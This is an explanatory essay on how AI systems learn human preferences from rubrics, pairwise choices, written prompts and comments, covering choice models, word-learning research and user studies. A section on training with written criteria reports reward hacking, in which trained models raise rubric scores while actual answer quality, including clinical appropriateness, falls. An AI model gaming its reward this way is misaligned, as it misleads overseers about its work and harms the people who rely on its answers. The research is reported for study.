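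No rule could reproduce every choice, because people disagree with one another and sometimes click carelessly. So the third of choices that the rules missed doesn't show that a third of people's preferences can't be written down. Chen and colleagues' general model, which used no information about the individual, did about as well on PRISM, one of the same three datasets. The pairs differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but together they suggest that much of the missing third is noise or personal taste.

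The principles are also an incomplete rule, because a list that favours both accuracy and brevity doesn't settle which matters more when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods agreed on only 73 per cent of comparisons, and the majority vote matched people's choices less often, 60.7 per cent of the time. Better-written principles raised that figure to 64.6 per cent. Different language models also disagreed about which answer a principle favoured in over a quarter of cases, compared with about a fifth when one model judged the same cases twice. Some of the success of a written constitution therefore depends on how the language model reading it fills in what the text leaves out.

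Later methods find the principles in different ways. In one, described by Clifford and colleagues, AI personas debate the principles. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) writes five candidate rubrics for each pair and revises or discards any that don't reproduce the original choice. This catches rubrics that contradict the choice, but a rubric can still pass if it gives a plausible reason that wasn't the person's own.

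### Training on written criteria alone

An incomplete rubric matters more once a developer uses it to choose between texts or train a model. Spangher and colleagues compared the texts that a trained model and a set of criteria each ranked highest. Among Reddit stories written for the same prompt, there were 170 cases where only one of the two top choices had been popular with readers. The popular story was the trained model's choice in 101 cases and the criteria's in 69. In a mix of AI-generated and human texts, the trained model's top choice ranked on average at about the 70th percentile under the criteria, while the criteria's top choice ranked at about the 60th percentile under the trained model. The criteria favoured stories with escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the trained model favoured rhythm, subtext and voice.

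The researchers conclude that selecting by written criteria loses more of the unwritten preference than selecting by the unwritten preference loses of the written criteria. The evidence is weak because the difference is modest, no people judged the generated texts, and the trained model could learn much of what the criteria measure. The researchers also didn't train a model to satisfy either predictor.

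Other researchers have trained models this way and got worse results than the rankings suggest. In a medical experiment from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI judges using a rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When similar judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in clinical consultations. Training raised the answers' score for covering the required content by five points but lowered their score for appropriateness by 28, to less than half its original level. All of these judges were AI models, so the results don't show how patients or doctors would choose.

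These failures can happen even when people can put the preference into words. In the clinical study, the researchers measured the drop in appropriateness using written criteria that they had kept out of training. A rubric can therefore do harm even in a field with a small articulability gap, if its author forgets something or gives it too little weight.

Including a quality in the rubric doesn't fully protect it either. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores on some qualities fell during training even as the total rose, because a model can do worse on one quality and make up for it on others. Their method compares answers on each quality separately and uses overall preferences to find qualities the rubric lacks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to succeed with a fixed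 template but can't add a criterion that was never in the rubric.

Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap first and suggest that rubrics are probably enough where it is small, but their own results call for some caution. The gap was smaller for which maths answers askers accepted (8 per cent) than for which answers received more votes (26 per cent), yet choosing by criteria instead of the trained model lowered the success rate more for accepted answers (6.7 percentage points) than for votes (4.1). When the candidates are close in quality, a small omission from the rubric can change which one is chosen. Developers who train on a rubric therefore also need a test that doesn't use it, such as asking people which of two answers they prefer overall.

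## What does pointing at a better option tell the system?

To learn from someone's click on the better of two options, a system needs an assumption about how people's picks depend on what they want. The usual assumption is that people tend to pick what they value more but sometimes slip. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write this as a choice model. When a person chooses among displayed candidates, the probability that they pick candidate c is:

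P(c) = exp(β × value of c) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the candidates

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks what they value more. At β = 0 they pick at random, and at very high β they almost always pick the best option. If β is 2 and one of two candidates has a value 1 higher than the other, the person picks it 88 per cent of the time. Only the product of β and value affects the result, so a careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones can produce the same pattern of clicks.

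Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people settle for options that are good enough on average. They assume as little as possible about people's mistakes beyond that. Real mistakes are often less orderly, but the formula is a workable starting point.

### From a click to a belief

The formula predicts picks from preferences, so the system uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from a pick to what the person wants. For each hypothesis about what the person wants, the system multiplies the probability it previously gave that hypothesis by the probability of the observed pick if the hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent.

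Suppose a café owner needs a logo. The system assigns equal probability to three hypotheses about what she wants: a hand-drawn logo, muted colours, or no border. A logo that has what she wants is worth 1 to her, one that doesn't is worth 0, and β is 2.

The system first shows her two hand-drawn logos. Logo A is muted and has a border, while logo B is bright and has no border. She picks A. The system then shows her two logos with borders. Logo C is hand-drawn and bright, while logo D is computer-drawn and muted. She picks D.

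| What she might want | Belief at the start | Chance of picking A over B | Belief after she picks A | Chance of picking D over C | Belief after she also picks D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn | 33% | 50% | 33% | 12% | 7% |
| Muted colours | 33% | 88% | 59% | 88% | 87% |
| No border | 33% | 12% | 8% | 50% | 7% |

Her first pick was a hand-drawn logo, but it did not change the system's belief that she wants a hand-drawn logo. Both candidates were hand-drawn, so someone who cared only about whether a logo was hand-drawn would have had no reason to prefer either. Her second pick sharply lowered that belief because this time the candidates differed in how they were drawn.

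Suppose the system had first shown logo A beside a computer-drawn copy of it, also muted and with a border. If she had picked A, the belief in "hand-drawn" would have risen to 47 per cent, and the other two would have fallen to 27 per cent each. She would have clicked on the same logo, but the click would have supported a different conclusion, because what a pick can mean depends on how the candidates differ.

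Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. A person compares a path over the rug with a path around it and picks the second, so the robot can conclude that it should avoid the rug. It learns nothing about whether reaching the far side matters, because both paths end there. If the person had instead demonstrated a path, the robot could also have learned that reaching the far side matters, since the person could have stopped anywhere but went there. To infer this, the robot has to guess what else the person considered doing, whereas a comparison shows it both options. Jeon and colleagues extend the same formula to instructions and corrections by treating each as a choice among things the person could have said or done.

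### Cutting the space of possible preferences

The café owner in this example wants exactly one thing, but people rarely do. A more flexible model gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features a candidate has. The owner's preferences are then three numbers, one each for hand-drawn, muted and borderless, which together define a point in three-dimensional space.

When she picks A over B, the weight for hand-drawn counts equally on both sides and cancels out. A has muted colours and B has no border, so her pick implies that muted colours matter to her at least as much as the absence of a border. Picking D over C implies that muted colours also matter at least as much as a hand-drawn look. Each comparison corresponds to a flat plane through the space of possible preferences, and the pick shows which side of the plane her preferences are on. In general, if **w** is the list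 of weights and φ(A) and φ(B) are the features of two candidates, picking A over B implies:

**w** · (φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0

A system that treats each of her picks as certainly correct discards everything on the other side of the plane. This is efficient, but one mistaken pick can permanently rule out her real preferences. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) shows that methods of this kind are highly vulnerable to false answers unless their designers plan for them. A system that uses the choice model with a moderate β only raises the probability of the chosen side, so later picks can correct an early mistake.

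### How much one pick can carry

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A pick among k candidates carries at most log₂(k) bits, which is one bit for a pair, two for four candidates and three for eight. The bound follows from a standard identity:

information = uncertainty about the pick − uncertainty about the pick if one knew the person's preferences

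The first term reaches its maximum, log₂(k), when every candidate is equally likely to win. The second term can't be negative, so the difference can't exceed log₂(k).

Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, calculate how much mistakes lower this limit. For example, someone who clicks on the wrong one of two options 12 per cent of the time, whatever the options are, conveys at most 0.47 bits per click. The café owner's first click conveyed less, about 0.32 bits, because the pair also could not show whether she wanted a hand-drawn logo. Her two clicks reduced the system's uncertainty from 1.58 bits to 0.70.

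With a thousand equally likely hypotheses, even a person who never makes a mistake needs at least ten pairwise picks to identify the right one. Showing more candidates at once helps only modestly, because each doubling of the number shown adds at most one bit of information per pick and doubles what the person has to look at.

The same identity shows how to choose a good pair. The system should be unable to predict the person's answer, which makes the first term large, but the person should find it easy to answer, which makes the second term small. Two almost identical logos make a bad pair because the owner's answer would be nearly random whatever she wanted.

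*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes how robot designers have a program search, after every answer, for the pair expected to give the most information. Finding the best series of questions takes too much computation, so programs usually look only one question ahead. Pallone and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about mistakes, looking one question ahead is as good as any longer plan if the system can make up candidates freely. An image generator comes closer to meeting that condition than a shop with a fixed catalogue. A drawback of searching after every answer is that the person has to wait for the next pair.

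An older method asks the question expected to rule out the largest part of the remaining space of possible preferences. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares this method with choosing the most informative question, on simulated and real robot tasks. Choosing by information led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially early on. This fits the formula for information, which counts a question as less informative when the person is likely to be unsure of the answer.

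A system can also ask which feature decided a choice, such as whether the owner picked A for its colours or its border. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), adding such questions to comparisons made learning much faster, especially when people were fully aware of their own preferences. Nisbett and Wilson's work gives some reason to doubt that people usually have this awareness.

### Can pointing fix a meaning at all?

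Philosophers raised a more basic objection to pointing long before such systems existed. An *ostensive definition* explains a word by pointing at an example of what it means. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who points at two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". The listener may think "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. Pointing works only if the listener already knows whether the speaker means a number, a colour or a kind of object.

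In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine describes a linguist among speakers of a completely unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. More pointing won't settle it, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. *Bayesian inference in word learning* (Perfors, 2014) gives similar possible meanings for "dog", including furry animals 93 million miles from the sun.

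The café owner's clicks have the same problem. She may have liked the particular brown in logos A and D, or the logos may have reminded her of a shop she went to as a child. The system still gave "muted colours" a probability of 87 per cent, because it only divides probability among the hypotheses it started with.

Choosing between candidates tells the system more than pointing at a single thing, because features the candidates share can't explain the choice. But it can't separate two features that always occur together. If every muted logo on offer also has thin lines, no number of picks will show which of the two features the user likes. This is a practical form of Quine's problem, and it does no harm until someone offers the user a muted logo with thick lines.

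In practice, people learn new words from a handful of examples, and Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) proposed a Bayesian explanation. Learners begin with a limited set of plausible meanings, so they hardly consider one like "undetached dog parts". They also notice coincidences. If someone points out three Dalmatians in a row and calls each a "fep", learners will probably infer that the word means Dalmatian, because it would be odd for all three to be Dalmatians if it meant any dog.

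The *size principle* makes this precise. If a teacher draws n examples at random from everything a word covers, the probability of getting those examples is (1/size)ⁿ, where "size" is the number of things the word covers. In a kennel with 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians, one Dalmatian called a "fep" favours the meaning "Dalmatian" over "dog" by 10 to 1, and three favour it by 1,000 to 1, before accounting for how plausible each meaning was beforehand.

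The evidence mostly supports the idea that people reason like this, though not in every setting. *Still Suspicious* (Lewis and Frank, 2018) reports twelve online experiments with adults. People applied a new word to fewer other dogs after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one, and the effect was large. But it disappeared or reversed when the trials with three examples came before the trial with one. In *When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (2011), children who knew more about the categories showed the effect less, which is a problem for an account that explains the effect by what learners already know.

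Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data from 520 people to see how much visual resemblance could explain how people extend a new word. After three examples of one narrow kind, such as Dalmatians, people applied the word to 1.1 per cent of the items that shared only a broad category with the examples, such as other animals. After three varied examples from the broad category, they applied it to 77.5 per cent. The average visual distance between examples and test items differed only modestly between the two cases, so resemblance to the average example can't account for most of the increase. The increase is weaker evidence for the size principle, since seeing three different animals rules out the meaning "Dalmatian" without any reasoning about coincidences.

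The Bayesian account explains how pointing can work between people who find the same meanings plausible, but it doesn't refute Quine's logic, and a computer system may not share those people's expectations. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025), language models reasoned more like people about suspicious coincidences when they had access to the possible hypotheses. With that access, OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, matched human answers almost perfectly on a task about sets of numbers.

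When the examples are someone's picks, applying the size principle also requires accounting for the options they were shown. If the café owner chooses three muted logos from a wide range, that suggests she prefers muted logos. Her picks are not evidence of that preference if the system showed her only muted logos, and a system that doesn't account for this will become confident without good reason.

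### Examples chosen to teach

People often choose examples to be understood. Suppose a teacher wants to explain "even number" with three examples. A random draw with replacement is as likely to produce 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but only the second set shows a learner that the term doesn't just mean "the number 2". The example comes from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a study that first appeared in 2016.

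Ho and colleagues model a teacher as someone who thinks about what a learner will conclude. A person who is merely *doing* a task acts to get a good result. A person who is *showing* it picks the action that would most raise an observer's belief in the right goal, and may accept a detour to do so. In symbols, where α sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest demonstration:

P(show this action) is proportional to P(observer infers the right goal from this action)^α

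They tested this in two experiments with 60 people each. In the first, people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Half only had to reach the right goal, and the other half had to show a partner which one it was. Reaching the goal would have shown the partner anyway, but people who were showing more often took a route that ruled out the other goals along the way. They did so in an average of 1.8 of the three trials, compared with 1.1 for those who only had to reach the goal.

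The second experiment used coloured tiles, some of which lost people points. People doing the task took the shortest safe route. People demonstrating it wandered across several safe colours and went back over tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing the task. The extra steps didn't help complete the task, but they showed an observer which tiles were safe. A standard learning algorithm worked out the tiles' true values better from these routes than from the efficient ones, even though it was designed to learn from people doing the task rather than teaching it.

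Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, found something similar with necklaces. They asked 151 people to teach three short bead patterns with a single ten-bead necklace containing all three. A necklace can contain many patterns by accident. For one set of patterns, a simple necklace was compatible with 13 wrong answers and a more jumbled one with 46. Teachers tended to make simple necklaces, and 295 learners did better with these than with necklaces drawn at random from all the valid ones.

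The learners also did better with human teachers than with a program that chose necklaces to leave few wrong interpretations. The teachers seem to have arranged the patterns from left to right, expecting learners to read them that way. Even so, learners identified only about one of the three patterns on average, so a single example leaves a lot open even when it is well chosen.

The owner who clicks on a logo has less freedom than these teachers, because the system usually chooses the candidates. She can't do the equivalent of taking a detour across the safe tiles. She can only pick from the pair she is shown, so the system has to choose the revealing examples. If she does try to teach, for instance by clicking on an ugly muted logo to make a point about colour, the choice model will count the click as a sign that she likes the ugly logo. Ho and colleagues' result suggests that deliberate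 teaching can help even a naive learner, but their teachers could choose from many routes rather than two pictures.

### Why pointing costs the person little

To pick a logo, the owner only has to recognise which one she likes better. She doesn't have to describe it, and she and the system don't need a shared name for the style. Pointing saves the most effort when people can take in the options at a glance, as they can with pictures, and less when they have to compare two long reports.

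The best evidence on effort comes from studies of people who point at things while instructing a machine. People in these studies mostly point to identify an object or a place, not to show which option is better, so the studies provide more direct evidence about the effort of finding words than about the effort of judging between options.

In his master's thesis, *Implementation and Evaluation of multimodal input/output channels for task-based industrial robot programming*, Profanter (2014) had 30 people program a robot to move, assemble and weld parts using a touchscreen, a tracked pen, speech, and pointing by hand. On the whole, participants said speech took the most thought and pointing by hand the least, although the women found the touchscreen easiest. Pointing by hand was also the favourite way to select an object. With speech, people had to know what the object was called.

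A hidden experimenter interpreted the spoken commands, so poor speech recognition can't explain this. Participants could talk as they would to a human worker, yet many weren't sure which words they could use. Nearly all participants struggled to describe how a bearing should sit on an axle with the centres aligned. Their only other option for that task was a touchscreen editor in which they moved the parts themselves, and 25 of the 30 preferred it.

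People have combined speech and pointing since at least 1980, when Richard Bolt's Put-That-There system let users move shapes on a large screen. Users spoke the action and pointed to show what "that" and "there" meant. *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2027), released in October 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, extends the idea to movement. A user can say "put a door on this gate, opening like this" while pointing at the gate and tracing the door's swing with a hand.

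Twelve people used the system to reproduce animations, such as a door that opened in a particular way, a flock of birds or a flag in the wind. They saw each target as a moving image with no description. They said they were satisfied with their result in 47 per cent of trials with speech alone, 69 per cent with speech and pointing, and 89 per cent when they could also show sizes and movements with their hands. The difference was largest for the door, which three of the twelve finished with speech alone and all twelve finished with the full system.

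Only the difference between speech alone and the full system was statistically reliable. The gain from pointing alone could be due to chance. The study also found no reliable difference in how closely the results matched the targets, how long people took or how many words they used. Participants judged for themselves whether they had completed a task. The study is therefore good evidence that people felt better able to get what they wanted when they could use their hands, but weak evidence that pointing alone had this effect.

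Participants kept pointing when they could also demonstrate a movement. They pointed in about 80 per cent of their turns in both conditions that allowed pointing, and demonstrated a movement in 21 per cent of turns with the full system. One said that speaking, pointing and showing followed the "common logics of what, where, how". Participants used words to name the kind of thing, which was often the easy part here, and their hands to show where and how. When the full system asked a clarifying question, they used their hands in 93 per cent of replies.

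Using the hands took physical effort. People rated the physical demand at 3 out of 100 for speech alone, 19 with pointing added and 23 with the full system. The study didn't find a reliable difference in mental demand, though one would expect not having to find words to reduce it. Clicking on a screen takes much less effort than holding up an arm, but someone still has to draw the candidate logos before the owner can point at one.

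## Do people convey more by choosing or by writing?

Picking a logo may take less effort than describing one, but it doesn't necessarily give an AI system more information. Researchers can compare the two methods by giving one AI agent a person's choices and another the same person's written instructions, then checking which agent better predicts what the person does next. Similar tests have had conflicting results. Choices did slightly better in a test with gambles, while words did as well or better in most tests with news articles, films and a robot.

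### A test with gambles

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, studied 267 American adults who chose between lotteries. Each person made 13 choices and then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and they had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. They had a reason to write it well, because an agent's picks could determine their bonus. They then made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had to predict the new choices from the person's earlier ones, and another had to predict them from the prompt.

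| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Choices led to three percentage points more correct answers than prompts did. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a question out of thirteen. An agent with no information about the person already got 65 per cent right, partly because in some pairs one lottery was plainly better. Choices raised that score by nine points and prompts by six, about two-thirds as much.

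Agents given people's choices did better than agents given their prompts on every type of question, including the easy ones, where they scored 99 and 95 per cent respectively. People's prompts used "highest" and "chance" far more often than Claude's did, so some people may have written rules of thumb, such as always taking the better chance of winning. Such a rule can give the wrong answer even on an easy question if the likelier prize is tiny.

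Two of the 13 choices were enough for an agent to do as well as the prompt, if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal inconsistent attitudes to risk. Two easy choices weren't enough, because almost everyone answers easy questions the same way.

### Why the prompts fell short

The missing three points could be something words can't express, or something people failed to write. To find out which, Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt from each person's 13 choices, following the instructions people had received. An agent given Claude's prompt got 73 per cent right, statistically indistinguishable from the agent given the choices themselves. Claude knew nothing about the person beyond those choices, so words could convey nearly everything the agent could learn from the choices.

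Claude's prompts were also longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for people's own. Ellis and Huang conclude that people find it hard to put their preferences into words, but many may have been able to write more and just not bothered. The gap was smaller among people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI, which fits either explanation.

A capable writer with all the data can also write a poor prompt. When the researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, only 71 per cent of its predictions were correct using its own prompts, compared with 74 per cent using Claude's. GPT-5.4 could evidently use a good description of someone's attitude to risk, but was worse at writing one.

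The researchers' second piece of evidence is weaker. They measured how similar each person's prompt was to Claude's. By their estimates, the average size of the difference between the two agents, in either direction, falls from 16 points for completely dissimilar prompts to about 8 for identical ones. The difference therefore shrinks by about half, rather than essentially disappearing as they say. Similarity also explains only about 1 per cent of the variation between people.

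Choices had the largest advantage among people with inconsistent attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a sure prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller one. Both chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so the standard theory of rational choice predicts the same preference in both pairs. The economist Maurice Allais described such patterns in 1953.

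Among people who showed no such reversals, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional reversal lowered the accuracy of the agent given the prompt by 4.1 points and that of the agent given the choices by 2.6 points. Ellis and Huang suggest that the preferences of people with more reversals have more parts, which they would have to describe one by one but which their choices combine automatically. Carelessness could also explain some of the pattern, because a careless person may both contradict themselves and write a poor prompt.

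People also differed in whether choosing or writing worked better for them. The agent with the choices did better for 46 per cent of people, the agent with the prompt for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Some of these differences are probably noise, because with only 13 test questions a single lucky guess changes a score by almost eight points.

People were poor judges of which agent would serve them better. Each had to hand their decisions to one of the two, and leaving out ties, 56 per cent picked the more accurate one, which isn't reliably better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their expectations were the problem. Those who chose the agent with their prompt thought it was better, but on average it was worse. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that people will pick the right channel if offered both.

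The test's design could favour either choosing or writing. People wrote their prompts after making 13 choices and could look back at them, which probably made the prompts better than ones written from scratch. But the researchers judged both agents on new choices between similar lotteries, which favours an agent that has already seen such choices. The test also provides little evidence about taste, because a lottery is a short list of prizes and probabilities, while a toast or a logo has qualities that nobody has listed.

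### One message against sixteen comparisons

The strongest result in favour of words comes from *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its program looks for the best settings for something, such as the dimensions of a car, when only a person can say which results are good. In each round, it tries several settings and asks the person about the results. With one message from the person per round, it matched or outperformed standard methods that received 8 to 16 comparisons per round.

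A language model, Llama 3.3, played the user in this experiment, and no people took part. The model was given a written description of its assigned preferences, so it never had to work them out, which is the hardest part for someone like the woman with the toast. The experiment therefore shows how much a well-informed message can convey, but it didn't measure how much people manage to put into one.

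One message can be worth so many comparisons because the program can apply it to many pairs of results. In each round, a language model reads everything the user has written so far and judges which result the user would prefer in up to 64 pairs that the program has already obtained. A statistical model learns from these judgements and suggests the next settings to try. If the user writes that safety matters more than weight, the language model can apply this to dozens of pairs that nobody has asked the user about, whereas a click on one pair of cars gives the answer for that pair only.

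Asking the language model to compare results also worked better than asking it to score each one. Christiano argued that people find comparing easier than scoring, and something similar seems to be true of the language model.

The advantage of words was largest at the start and shrank over the rounds until the standard methods caught up. A general statement of goals helps most when the program has no information yet, and later messages add less. The program also had a small head start because it asked the user about their overall goals before the first round. On the other hand, the comparisons it competed against contained no errors, unlike those made by real people.

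In another test, the results were summaries of news articles instead of measurements. The language method matched the strongest standard methods when those methods received as much feedback as the setup allowed, and improved faster than the standard methods when they received less. The simulated user's preferences still came from a formula based on measures such as readability, so the test didn't assess literary taste.

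### Telling a robot what to change

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had ten people teach a robot arm to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan on the stove. In one condition, people watched two movements and picked the better one. In the other, they watched one movement and typed a comment in *comparative language*, such as "move faster", which says how the next attempt should differ from the last. Everyone did 20 rounds of each, and half of them started with the comments.

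After every five rounds, people rated the movement that the robot had learned to rank highest. Overall, they gave higher ratings when the robot had learned from comments, and the difference was statistically significant. In a survey afterwards, they also scored the comment-based method 23.9 per cent higher on average.

The robot draws two inferences from each comment. Its program represents a movement as a list of numbers and a comment as a change to those numbers, so adding the two gives an imaginary improved movement. The program treats the comment as a choice of this improved movement over the one the person saw, using the same kind of choice model as for a click. It also assumes that the person mentioned the most important improvement. Someone who says "move farther from the pan" could have asked for more speed but didn't, so the program infers that distance from the pan mattered more.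 In simulations, using both inferences worked better than using either alone.

This helps explain why a comment can be more informative than a click. A person who clicks chooses between two movements, while a person who comments chooses from everything they could have said. A comment also names the quality to change, which the program would have to infer from later comparisons after a click. But "faster" gives only the direction of the change, so the robot still needs further comments to find the right speed.

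The robot was well prepared for the comments it received, because the researchers had already trained it on 321 movements and 496 sentences about three qualities: speed, distance from the pan and success in picking up the spoon. They also told participants to aim for the spoon, avoid the pan and adjust the speed if they wished, which gave people words for what they wanted that the robot had already learned. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* that the robot can only use comments about things covered in its training. A person who wanted the arm to move less nervously might have had more success by pointing at a better movement.

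### Answering questions instead of writing a prompt

The people in Ellis and Huang's test had to decide for themselves what to put in a prompt. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to have a language model ask questions. They gave 388 people five minutes each with one of four methods: writing a prompt, answering open questions (such as what their hobbies were), answering yes-or-no questions, or judging examples that the model made up. OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, asked the questions and then predicted each person's judgements on new cases.

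In three tasks, people said which news articles they would like to read, when it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text looked like valid email addresses. Li and colleagues scored each method by how much probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answers, and gave more credit to methods that improved quickly.

Open questions did better than written prompts for articles and email addresses, and about as well for the moral question. For articles, the researchers also had two groups judge real articles from a large collection, each by a different method, and open questions did better than both. So people conveyed more in words than by judging examples, but only when the model helped them decide what to write about.

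Unaided writing failed most clearly in the email task, where predictions were slightly worse with people's prompts than with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". This is the same problem as the forgotten suitcase. The drop was small enough to be chance, but a rule like this could mislead a model.

People also overestimated how complete their prompts were. Those who wrote prompts about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the moral question, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

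These results don't show that words beat choices in general. The people who judged examples said whether they liked each item on its own and never compared two candidates. Some of the advantage was also in speed, and after the full five minutes the differences between methods weren't always statistically significant. When Li and colleagues gave the same conversations to a newer model, GPT-4o, open questions still did best for articles but no longer for email addresses. GPT-4o was more easily misled by an answer that a person later contradicted.

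*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) compared open questions with choices between pairs, again using news articles, with about 40 people per method. Each option in a pair combined two of ten features, such as whether an article discusses science. People saw a description of each option along with examples. A program picked each pair to be as informative as possible, and people spent five minutes answering. They then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles.

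The result depended on what made the predictions. When GPT-4 predicted from people's answers, open questions did far better than choices. When a Bayesian model learned from the choices and kept a running estimate of each feature's weight, choices did better than open questions. People had answered the same kind of questions in the same amount of time, so their choices must have contained information that GPT-4 didn't extract well.

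GPT-4's weakness may explain part of the conflict with Ellis and Huang. Their agent used a much newer model. Given people's choices, it did about as well as a standard economic model fitted to the same choices, which got 75 per cent right. In Handa and colleagues' study, GPT-4 made poor use of the choices, which made words look better than they were.

### How important people say things are

Companies face a similar question when they want to know what matters to their customers. They can ask customers how important price, brand and battery life are, or show them several products and infer each attribute's importance from their choices. Marketing researchers call the second approach *conjoint analysis*.

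Handa and colleagues tried both approaches with news. They asked people to rank the ten features by importance and turned each ranking into weights in two different ways. These weights predicted people's choices of articles less accurately than the weights the Bayesian model had learned from people's choices. The researchers conclude that people's own rankings are a poor guide to what they prefer.

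Part of the problem is that a ranking leaves out how much each topic matters, even when the person ranks the topics correctly. Suppose a reader cares most about science, then travel, then food. If these are worth 5, 3 and 2.5 points to her, she'll choose an article about travel and food over one about science, by 5.5 points to 5. If science is worth 7, her ranking is the same but she'll choose the science article. When the researchers reduced the Bayesian model's own weights to a ranking, its predictions got worse too. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that exact weights matter than that people don't know what they care about.

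Other results suggest that people know something about their priorities. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, people who said they cared about an attribute favoured AI models that others saw as strong on it. But few people can say that science is worth 1.4 times as much to them as travel. A system can estimate such ratios from a series of choices, provided the choices force people to give up one thing for another.

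### Time and effort

Writing can be quicker than choosing. In the robot study, people took 11.3 per cent less time per round to watch one movement and type a comment than to watch two movements and pick one. Nine of the ten participants were satisfied with the time commenting took, but only one was satisfied with the time comparing took. Typing took time, but so did watching a second movement and deciding between two that were nearly the same. Commenting times varied more than comparison times, because some people wrote whole sentences.

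Even so, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient and only six found comments convenient, so a slower method can still feel easier to use.

For news articles, moral questions and email addresses, people generally found answering a model's questions less demanding than writing a prompt. Yes-or-no questions and examples were the least demanding. Open questions were more demanding but got better results on two of the three tasks, so developers may have to trade accuracy against effort. Handa and colleagues found no such trade-off, since their participants reported similar mental demand for open questions and for choices.

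In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) asked 153 people to describe the films they liked and then to name five of them, and used each kind of answer to recommend other films. A typical person took 67 seconds to write the description and 174 seconds to name the films. People named films from memory, with the help of a search box, so these times don't show how long it would take to pick five from a displayed set.

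The descriptions and the lists of favourite titles were about equally useful. When a language model ranked randomly selected films, it scored 0.650 with the descriptions and 0.636 with the titles, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The difference is well within the margin of error. Ranking films by general popularity, with no information about the person, scored 0.624, so descriptions and titles were about equal partly because neither helped much. Many people wrote little more than that they liked comedies and disliked horror, and a list of five favourites may not convey much more.

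People also wrote a second description after naming their films, with the titles in front of them. This took 152 seconds and led to no better recommendations than the first description. Seeing examples therefore doesn't always improve what people write, so it is less clear how much seeing their choices helped the people in Ellis and Huang's test. Giving the model both the descriptions and the titles didn't clearly help either.

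Image generation is an obvious place to compare choosing with writing, since people can judge pictures at a glance but often struggle to describe a style. *Promptify* (2023) tests a tool that suggests wording for prompts and helps people sort through the resulting pictures. People's first prompts averaged 34 words with the tool and 9 in a standard interface, not counting common words such as "the". They preferred the pictures from the first prompts they wrote with the tool, and reported less mental demand and frustration when using it. The study doesn't compare writing with choosing, but it suggests that some of the difficulty of writing a prompt comes from starting with an empty text box.

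### Why the tests disagree

Words had the largest advantage over choices when the user was simulated and could look up its own preferences. The advantage was smaller with real people and appeared mainly when they had something to respond to, such as a question or the robot's last movement. Someone who says "faster" after watching a slow robot doesn't have to anticipate every way it might go wrong. People who wrote unaided did worse than people who answered questions, and their prompts were slightly less useful than their own choices between lotteries.

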